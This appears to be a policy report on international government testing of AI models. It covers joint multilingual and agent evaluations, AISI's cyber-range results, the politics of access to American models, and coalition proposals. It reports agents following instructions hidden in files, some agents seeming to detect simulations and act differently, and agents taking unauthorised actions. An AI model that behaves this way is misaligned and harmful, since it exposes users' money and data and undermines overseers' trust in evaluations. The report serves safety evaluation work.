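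Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. They did not disclose which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

The two models were most vulnerable to jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. In several languages, the models also tended to give a warning and then part of the harmful answer.

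Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand, also using Mistral Large. Its testers ran 40 hacking tasks ten times in English and ten times in Korean, and 13,000 questions from a French government benchmark ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this strand, but says that agreeing on prompts and using Inspect from the start made the results much quicker to review.

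This arrangement was efficient, but because Singapore ran nearly all the language tests and Britain all the cyber tests, fewer people could notice a mistake like the one in the maths test. The members did share the grading, which needs native speakers and which no single institute could have done well in ten languages.

### Agents that handle money and passwords

The third exercise was the largest. Members published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This time they tested agents, which can take actions such as sending an email or moving money. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

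For the first strand, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent ran on a larger closed-weight model and the other on a smaller open-weight model. The agents' tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to pay a stranger moved no real money. France and Kenya contributed tasks, and Kenya's included phishing and impersonation. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading in English.

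Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the user asked for something harmless, such as reading a file, and the agent had to ignore an instruction hidden in the file to send the user's money or private data to someone else. A third kind of task was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting several messages from a file when one of them contained a password.

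The pass rates were low. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* puts the figure for English at about 40% across both agents. The best result in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. The same summary contrasts the new results with a figure of about 99% from the conversational test in February. That 99% was a peak for a narrow part of the earlier test, so the fairest comparison is between averages:

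| Result | Conversations, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average across languages, better model | 85.1% | About 46% |
| Average across languages, other model | 73.7% | About 23% |
| Best result on a narrow part of the test | About 99% | About 60–70% |

The two exercises used different models, tasks and risks, and defined success differently, so even the averages do not show that turning a chatbot into an agent halves its safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and in some tasks it failed because it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers calculated the pass rate as a share of all tasks. That total apparently includes tasks in which a technical fault made it impossible to tell whether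 the agent would have behaved safely. Part of the drop therefore reflects agents' lack of skill and technical faults.

The sample was also small. A gap of two percentage points between languages amounts to about three tasks, and each agent tried each task only once per language. A few agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity for a social security application while advising the user to treat such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if the application had seemed real.

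Agents are probably harder to make safe than chatbots because they have more ways to cause harm and can pick up instructions from strangers. The exercise gives this view some support, but how much harder they are is still unknown.

In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, an AI agent searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than anything else the testers varied, so a model's success rate means very little unless the reader knows which tasks it covers. Under one set of conditions, Model E solved 67.5% of the easier benchmark and 10.5% of the harder one, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

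### AI judges and human graders

People can't read all the answers when a test produces tens of thousands, so evaluators increasingly use another AI model to mark them. In February 2025 the Network used one AI judge, from a different model family than the two models it marked, and compared its marks with people's.

The AI judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. They disagreed on between 6% and 9% of the answers in Farsi, French and Korean, and on 5% or less in each of the other four languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge detected a warning at the start of an answer but missed the harmful advice after it. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model explained what the test would need and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted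 this answer, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

Agents were harder for AI judges to mark because the judges had to follow a series of actions. In the July exercise, one AI judge disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. When an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges treated the request as innocent. In other cases, an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People generally failed the agent for starting, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

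After feedback from the February exercise, Singapore kept the AI verdicts off the main grading sheet in July so that they would not influence the human graders. If the February graders saw the AI's verdict first, some may have gone along with it, which would make their disagreement with the AI look smaller than it was.

Human graders were imperfect too. They sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had only a few graders, so a disagreement between an AI judge and a person does not always mean the AI judge was wrong. But the AI judges were usually more lenient than people (Mandarin was an exception in July), and in a safety test, being too lenient is more dangerous than being too strict. An institute could reasonably use an AI judge to sort the answers and have people check a sample of those it passes.

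### How the same test gives different results

Two allied institutes can download the same model and the same benchmark and still get different scores, because each institute has to choose the model's settings before testing begins.

One of these is temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A model writes by choosing one token after another from a list of candidates, each with a probability. Raising the temperature makes unlikely candidates more likely to be chosen. With only two candidates, one that had an 80% chance at a temperature of 1 would have about a 93% chance at 0.55 and a 77% chance at 1.15. When testers raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of different actions it tried rose by about 142%, but its average score on the easier cyber benchmark fell by 39%.

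Model F was much less sensitive. The testers had limited it to the 64 likeliest tokens and cut off the least likely of those, which probably kept its choices sensible at high temperatures. Two institutes can thus report the same temperature and still run a model quite differently. (The UK AI Security Institute's summary says that F was the sensitive model, but the detailed results from Seah and colleagues consistently point to E.)

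Token limits can also affect test results. Model E used its full allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance produced almost no extra successes because the model mostly repeated ideas that had already failed. A more capable model might make good use of the extra tokens, so an institute that copied this limit in 2026 could underestimate the model it was testing.

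Test results also vary by chance. On the easier cyber benchmark, Model E had a mix of successes and failures across its ten attempts on 49% of the puzzles, and Model F did on 57%. Two institutes that each tried such a puzzle once could get opposite results. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Most of the language results came from single runs, which is too few by that standard.

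Detailed instructions in the prompt seem to have helped Llama on the reading test, but in the cyber strand, two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning slightly lowered both models' scores. A statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect from the prompts. An institute therefore has to try several prompts on each new model and report how many it tried.

Translation can change what a question tests. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, then judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. Translators of the agent tests also had to deal with computer code. If they changed a person's name in the task but not in the agent's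 fake address book, the agent would search for a name the address book didn't contain.

The agent's tools and test computer can fail as well. One cyber puzzle told agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the test computer could not download a file that anyone could get with a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's, though some of those attempts would have failed anyway.

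Removing the agents' usual tool for running Python programs had less effect than the testers expected. The agents often found another way to run them. Scores fell slightly, but on the easier benchmark Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. Two institutes with different tools might therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree widely about how much it would cost an attacker.

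In the last step, scoring, graders had to decide whether sending a patient's details to a doctor was a leak, and whether unblocking a website was always unsafe. France's team noticed that the AI judges also had to work out whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew. The team wrote shorter instructions that removed this chance of error.

Most of these differences are easy to prevent once institutes have found them. Institutes can agree on the settings, publish the prompts and read a sample of the transcripts before they trust a score. Disagreements about what counts as harm are harder to resolve, because laws and social norms differ between countries.

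### What the members agreed on

On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions from the San Diego meeting. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
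- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its everyday behaviour;
- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them;
- estimate the uncertainty and make the conditions realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

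Much of this is ordinary good science, and several points come directly from mistakes in the joint exercises. The open questions are more contentious. Members had not agreed whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to share about dangerous capabilities, how strictly to standardise reports, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

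The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that individual institutes have since proposed to three of these questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. France's institute advised starting from the decision an evaluation will inform and asking which results would change it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, favours openness about aims and methods but recommends withholding sensitive material such as biological test questions and details of successful jailbreaks. This division resembles the one Thurnherr proposed, and allies could adopt it without much difficulty.

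In July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, the Network (NAAIMES) completed its first practical guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It offers a sensible answer to the puzzle of the reading scores. Evaluators should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they may give each model different prompts if they want to see the best it can do. The guide also recommends comparing AI judges with human judges on a representative sample and recording every change made while improving a prompt.

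The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers only automated tests that already exist. Its listed exclusions include red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, and the interpretation of results. These are most of what a government would need to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. The network's members planned to work on agents next.

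### Why a pass would not clear a model for release

In its February 2025 statement, the Network warned readers not to take the results of its exercises as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release.

A verdict that a model was too dangerous would have been almost pointless, because Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already available for anyone to download and their developers could not have recalled them. The testers did not set a score that would count as too dangerous. They also hid the models' identities in the most interesting comparisons, so customers could not find out which agent had passed only 23% of its tasks.

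Most of the tests were public too. The questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case a good score partly reflects memorization. Developers can also prepare a model for a test they know is coming. Private questions reduce both problems, but ten governments with no shared classified network would struggle to keep them private. None of the three exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is perhaps the clearest case for private questions.

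The exercises show that government testers from very different countries can run the same tests, find one another's mistakes and agree on how to fix them. They did this without exchanging secrets or passing any laws. A wider coalition could use the same methods on newer models if it had access to them.

By early December 2026 the network's members had published no fourth joint exercise, and the models tested in the first three were far behind the frontier. Closer cooperation has instead developed between pairs of countries, as in AISI's tests of American models before release. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

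## British testing of American models before release

AISI tests the most capable American models, often before their makers release them, and publishes some of what it finds. This is the closest existing case of one ally checking another's frontier models. The testing goes almost entirely one way because Britain has few models of its own for American officials to examine. The arrangement is also fragile, since for several weeks in autumn 2026 American companies launched new models without AISI testing them first, reportedly at the White House's request.

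### The agreement of 2024

The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing in April 2024, which records what they intend to do but which neither can enforce in court. The Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says the two countries' institutes would work together on research, safety evaluations and guidance, share information and exchange staff. AISI also described the memorandum as an agreement to test advanced models jointly and share access to them.

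The promise of shared access depended on the companies' cooperation, and each institute has made its own voluntary arrangements with them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, but do not oblige any company to show the same model to Britain.

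At first, the British and American institutes tested models together. In late 2024 they examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published joint reports on both models. Those models are now long out of date, and Britain's AISI published its main cyber evaluations of 2026 without an American co-author.

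### How a test runs

The company that develops a model decides whether AISI gets it, which version it gets and when. The time allowed can be very short. AISI had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI completed 12 runs of its hardest cyber test, and half of them took more than 15 hours each, so the testers almost certainly ran several copies of the model at once.

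OpenAI launched the model about five days after the test ended, and AISI published its report on 1 December, roughly two weeks after the launch. If the testers had found a fault that required retraining, OpenAI would have had to postpone the release or ship the model with the fault. Four days is enough to run tests prepared in advance, but hardly enough to design a new one if the model does something odd.

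The testers also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them off shows roughly what a thief could get out of a stolen copy, while testing with them on shows how hard an ordinary customer would have to work to get the same help. AISI tested Anthropic's Fable 5 with safeguards on, before the export directive of June 2026, and tested GPT-6.2 Astra with them off. A model that produces frightening results with its safeguards off can still be a fairly safe public product if the safeguards are good.

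Developers need more detail than the public does, because a company has to know how a tester got past a safeguard to fix it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives success rates, spending limits and the number of steps the model completed, but leaves out anything a reader could copy. It came out within a week of Anthropic announcing the model on 7 April, so customers and other governments could read an outside assessment while they were still judging how serious the risk was.

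Even a prompt report can go out of date quickly. In May, AISI said it had received a newer version of Mythos Preview that was better at cyberattacks than the one it had tested before release. An ally whose agreement allowed only one round of testing for each named model would have missed the improvement. Testers need continued access after launch and a promise from the developer to tell them when the model changes.

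### Three successes in ten

AISI has measured models' hacking skills since 2023, at first with simple questions and later with puzzles like those in the international network's third exercise. Before April 2025, no model could complete the puzzles AISI rates as expert-level, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to complete many stages in sequence, on several computers, without losing track of the attack. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

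Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score three or fewer out of ten in about one of every 18 such tests. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached the cap, so three in ten probably understates the success rate for an attacker who could pay for more tokens.

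Other features of the test made the model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. The range had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once given network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The testers had also told the model to attack, so the test did not show what it would do without that instruction.

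Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this revealed little about the model's skill with industrial machinery, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but together with the first success on Cooling Tower, it looks like real progress.

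### Zero Energy

After April, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find, unlike the earlier ranges, which Constantin notes all contained one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use its own way through a company network designed with likely attacks in mind.

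| Model | Range | Runs that solved it | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
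| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The two Astra models formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do any of this in its ranges before. One run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

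AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) sets out some reasons for caution. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the designers had intended. The error is the most awkward of these, because the range was supposed to show whether a model could manage without a way in that somebody had left open. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the range was not trivially easy. The gap between that model and the two newer ones is better evidence than the perfect scores. (A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of winning twelve times running.)

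A second institute could determine how much the error mattered by repeating the test on a corrected copy of the range. The international network found a scoring mistake this way in its joint exercises. Repeating the test would also be cheap, since at the median price all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have cost about $2,000 in model usage. The range itself took five months to build. Allies who want to share the burden of cyber testing should therefore start by sharing the cost of building ranges, and let each country run its own attempts.

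AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models reach "Critical", a threshold for cyber capability in the company's own rules. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, so the British finding confirmed an existing decision. The most visible consequence was for other organisations, which the NCSC told to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. That advice is useful, but a worrying finding by AISI currently leads to warnings for possible victims, while the company decides whether to change the product.

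### American results go out of public view

The relationship began to weaken on the American side in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the president's new executive order on AI. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who gave the instruction, and linked it to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

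Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied this, telling the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Officials seem to have disagreed privately over who was responsible for the work, since some thought the order gave a new group what CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

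If the report is right, CAISI could still pass results to Britain in private after the instruction, but outsiders reading a British report on an American model could no longer expect a public American one to compare it with. Without that comparison, which had been the easiest to make, British mistakes became harder to spot.

### A model that Britain did not get

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested, to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times for the claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, while comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper also reported that unnamed British officials feared American AI companies were turning protectionist.

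Public statements confirm that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, so this does not depend on those officials. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and de Zoete publicly acknowledged that AISI lacked access. Anthropic gave no reasons at the time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the model had relaxed safeguards, which makes it more useful to defenders and more interesting to test.

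The British government avoided a dispute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. At that point, the one model missing from pre-release testing could still have been an exception.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until the American government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the three September releases as the models affected. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official.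 The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

All of these sources were anonymous. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The account is probably true, because officials from both governments gave it and one of them was defending the policy. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

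The senior official said the United States wanted to review new models first, to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official pointed out that the companies were American and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The aim is reasonable, since a few weeks to fix problems quietly are useful. The claim about long-standing policy is harder to judge. AISI had tested Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits the official's account only if American agencies had finished reviewing both in time. A request to wait can also amount to a refusal, because AISI loses the chance to test a model before release if the company launches it during the wait.

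AISI's findings on American models kept appearing during the interruption. On 29 September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model had created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated software projects. No real systems were involved. A testing institute that loses access to new models can keep publishing for a while because it still has results from older ones.

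### The reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind (summarised in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). AISI was to regain access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that the president's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. According to Reuters, the companies could now share models with Britain without falling foul of the administration, so sharing was allowed but not required.

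The best public confirmation came a month later, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. This shows that OpenAI has gone back to the old practice, but it does not show that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done so. The published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. AISI says it expects to test frontier models from other companies in future.

The reversal did not end the political disagreement. On the day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to give a speech saying that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves, whereas President Trump has argued that they largely should be. Butcher expected the two governments to disagree over regulation almost immediately. AISI's access is now exposed to disputes about subjects other than testing. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, had already suggested in September that Britain might get earlier access to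 American software if it censored less online speech.

### What the companies and Washington gain

AISI's testing gives developers outside support for claims that sceptics could take for advertising. Anthropic called Mythos Preview exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, pointed to AISI's report as independent analysis that backed up the claim. AISI, a government body that sells nothing, likewise supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Developers also get skilled testing that they would otherwise have to hire people to do, and AISI brings the NCSC's knowledge of how attackers and defenders behave.

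Some of the findings are unwelcome, and these may be the most valuable. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 testers at AISI caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. A company would rather learn of such behaviour from a British official than from a customer who has lost files, but it might also be tempted to avoid a tester that keeps publishing such findings. The White House's request is a simpler explanation for what happened in September, but because the scheme is voluntary, that temptation can't be ruled out as a cause.

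The American government also benefits from British testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, Washington was turning away help from the team with more capacity. Since the reported instruction to CAISI, British reports have also become one of the few government sources from which American hospitals, banks and power companies can learn what American models can do.

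But testing also carries a risk of leaks, which depends on the form of access. A tester who sends questions to a model on the company's own computers never holds the weights, and could expose only accounts and results. The companies' own defences may be a bigger worry. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that the companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their best models. On that view, keeping British testers out would close one minor route for leaks but leave the models vulnerable to theft from the companies themselves.

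Britain and the United States could share the work of guarding the models. An interim report on securing frontier AI, released by RAND and Oxford in June 2026, proposed that the two countries hold joint exercises and share intelligence about who is attacking and how. In an exercise, officials from both countries and a developer's security staff might rehearse their response to the theft of a model's weights and work out who needs to contact whom. Shared intelligence could warn a company in California about an intrusion that British agencies had seen first. Neither activity would show whether a model is dangerous, so they could not replace AISI's tests. They would give Britain something to offer besides testing, and the US government another reason to work closely with British specialists.

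### Expertise without a right

AISI has the staff, the test ranges and a record of publishing results that companies might dislike, but it has no legal right of access to American models. The developer can refuse access, and the White House can in effect block it too, having interrupted the testing with a request. As far as is publicly known, the White House needed no new law and did not have to give Britain notice or a date when access would resume.

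The 2024 memorandum was little help because it committed the two institutes to cooperate, while the pressure in September came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and fell on private companies. Britain regained access by lobbying, within about three weeks of Politico's report. It could do so as a close ally with a well-connected minister, but South Korea or Canada might have waited longer.

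Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change said the withheld model was only the start, and that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a foreign institute with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The administration's decision to restore access in October counts against McBride's prediction so far, but doesn't undermine the reasoning, because the administration could withdraw access again as easily.

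Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing compulsory. A British law could require companies to submit models to AISI before selling them in Britain, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. The models that most worry governments often have the fewest customers, and Britain cannot use access to its market as leverage over models that are not sold there. Narayan's planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill are narrower still, as they concern how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Butcher mentions no new testing power.

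A compulsory scheme could also lead companies to do only the minimum, a problem the voluntary scheme has mostly avoided. Companies now give AISI models with the safeguards removed, but if the law required only access, a reluctant developer could supply the public version and offer little help in using it.

Washington could remove much of the uncertainty and still keep the priority it asked for. If American agencies need time to repair their own systems, the government could take a head start of fixed length, perhaps ten days, after which AISI would begin testing. The launch would have to come late enough to leave AISI some time. Britain would know when it could start, and developers could plan around that date. The September request, as Politico described it, set no limit on the head start.

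## From the D10 to a US-led coalition on AI

Britain regained access to American models by lobbying Washington on its own. A standing coalition of democracies might give all its members a firmer claim to access, and American diplomats and think tanks have promoted versions of one since 2008. The first proposals covered foreign policy in general, and later ones covered mobile phone networks. Since 2024, three more detailed plans have applied the idea to AI, and the United States has set up a group, Pax Silica, to secure the chips and minerals that AI depends on.

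### A club for 5G

The D10 began at the US State Department, whose planning staff held talks in 2008 with their counterparts from allied countries. Two American planners, Ash Jain and David Gordon, wanted to make the talks permanent. Jain later joined the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, which in 2014 started a D-10 Strategy Forum for officials and outside experts. It lists nine meetings, the last in 2022. The EU is the forum's tenth participant, while India has attended only as an occasional observer.

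In May 2020 the British government proposed a different group of ten, with India in place of the EU, and the single task of finding alternatives to Huawei's 5G mobile equipment. The Chinese company dominated the market, and several governments feared that China could use the equipment to spy. According to the South China Morning Post's *Britain wants US to form a 10-nation 5G alliance*, one option was for the ten to steer investment into their own telecoms companies. But Europe's only alternatives to Huawei were Nokia, from Finland, and Ericsson, from Sweden, and neither country was in the proposed group.

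The Atlantic Council's *The UK is forging a 5G club of democracies* pointed out that the ten also disagreed about Huawei itself. Australia and Japan had banned its 5G equipment. Britain kept it out of the most sensitive parts of the network and capped its share at 35%. South Korea saw little security risk, India had let Huawei into its 5G trials, and Canada, France, Germany and Italy had not banned it.

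In *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed a "T-12" of democracies chosen for their technology. It included Finland, Sweden and Israel but left out Italy. The group would be informal, with no secretariat. Members would start by exchanging information on supply chains and Chinese equipment, and agree on rules for technologies such as facial recognition. AI safety was one of many topics the essay proposed for the group.

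As Britain prepared to host the G7 in Cornwall in June 2021, Jain, Kroenig and colleagues (2021) proposed a more formal version in *From the G7 to a D-10*. They wanted members with a shared strategic outlook and global influence, so they chose the EU as the tenth and left India, South Africa and Brazil for later. The ten members accounted for about 60% of the world economy. The D-10 would set common norms for advanced technologies, strengthen supply chains and work on many other issues, from trade to nuclear proliferation. They said it would not be a security alliance or a way to contain China, but they also wanted it to counter Chinese threats and coordinate defence strategies. A year later, *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (Jain and Kroenig, 2022) proposed an alliance for technology alone.

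Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, invited the leaders of Australia, India, South Korea and South Africa to Cornwall, but the government kept the D10 off the official agenda. *The D10 Initiative and Japan* (2021) attributes the retreat to opposition inside the G7. France, Germany and Italy worried about joining what might look like an anti-Chinese bloc. India's treatment of religious minorities made it an awkward candidate for a club based on democratic values. Many Japanese did not want another Asian country, especially South Korea, to join the leading democracies. In a 2021 poll, support for the idea was highest in the countries that would have gained a seat: 67% in India, 63% in Australia and 57% in South Korea. Fewer than half of people in Japan, Germany, France and Italy liked it.

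The D10's backers asked governments to agree on which countries were leading democracies before those governments had agreed on much to do together. The later plans for AI depend more on what members promise to do than on what kind of states they are.

### Three plans for AI

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a coalition to find out what hostile users could do with advanced AI and to prepare defences. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that countries accept safety rules in return for a share of AI's benefits. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) called for a coalition that would combine safety rules, chip controls and mutual defence. Amodei thanked Fontaine for comments on drafts, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, who both worked on *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*.

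| | Zelikow and colleagues | O'Keefe | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Britain and the US first, then other allies by negotiation | Most countries that accept the commitments, with US allies at the core | Democracies first, then any country that meets the standards |
| What members share | Threat assessments, expertise and defences | Access to safe models, computing power, training or cash | Chips, chip-making equipment, economic benefits and AI-based defence |
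| Who tests | Government institutes and companies | Each country's own system, with outside checks on how well it works | A government agency or licensed private testers |
| What outsiders are denied | The most sensitive defence work | Advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models | Advanced chips and chip-making equipment, if they are adversaries |
| What follows a bad finding | New defences, and possibly lawsuits | Limits on the model's release | The government can block or reverse the release |

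### A small circle for dangerous work

Zelikow and colleagues published their plan through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. They distinguished between testing a company's product and working out what an enemy could do, since a hostile state could train a very different model on military or police data. To prepare for that, the coalition would probably have to build models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm".

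This work needs few participants and very tight security, so the plan starts with the British and American institutes, which were already testing models together in 2024. Zelikow and colleagues would not automatically invite the rest of the Five Eyes, because that partnership grew out of wartime signals intelligence. They expected choosing further allies to be among the hardest decisions.

Companies would do much of the product testing, since they have most of the money and expertise, but the institutes would need enough skill to judge the results independently. The coalition would not regulate anyone and would stay separate from national regulators, presumably so that companies could trust it with their secrets. A bad finding could still hurt a company, because courts often rely on expert analysis to decide whether a product was unreasonably dangerous. If an institute found catastrophic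 risks that clearly outweighed a model's usefulness, Zelikow and colleagues thought the liability could bankrupt even the largest firms. Such liability would not require a new licensing law, but a court would struggle to use a finding that stayed classified.

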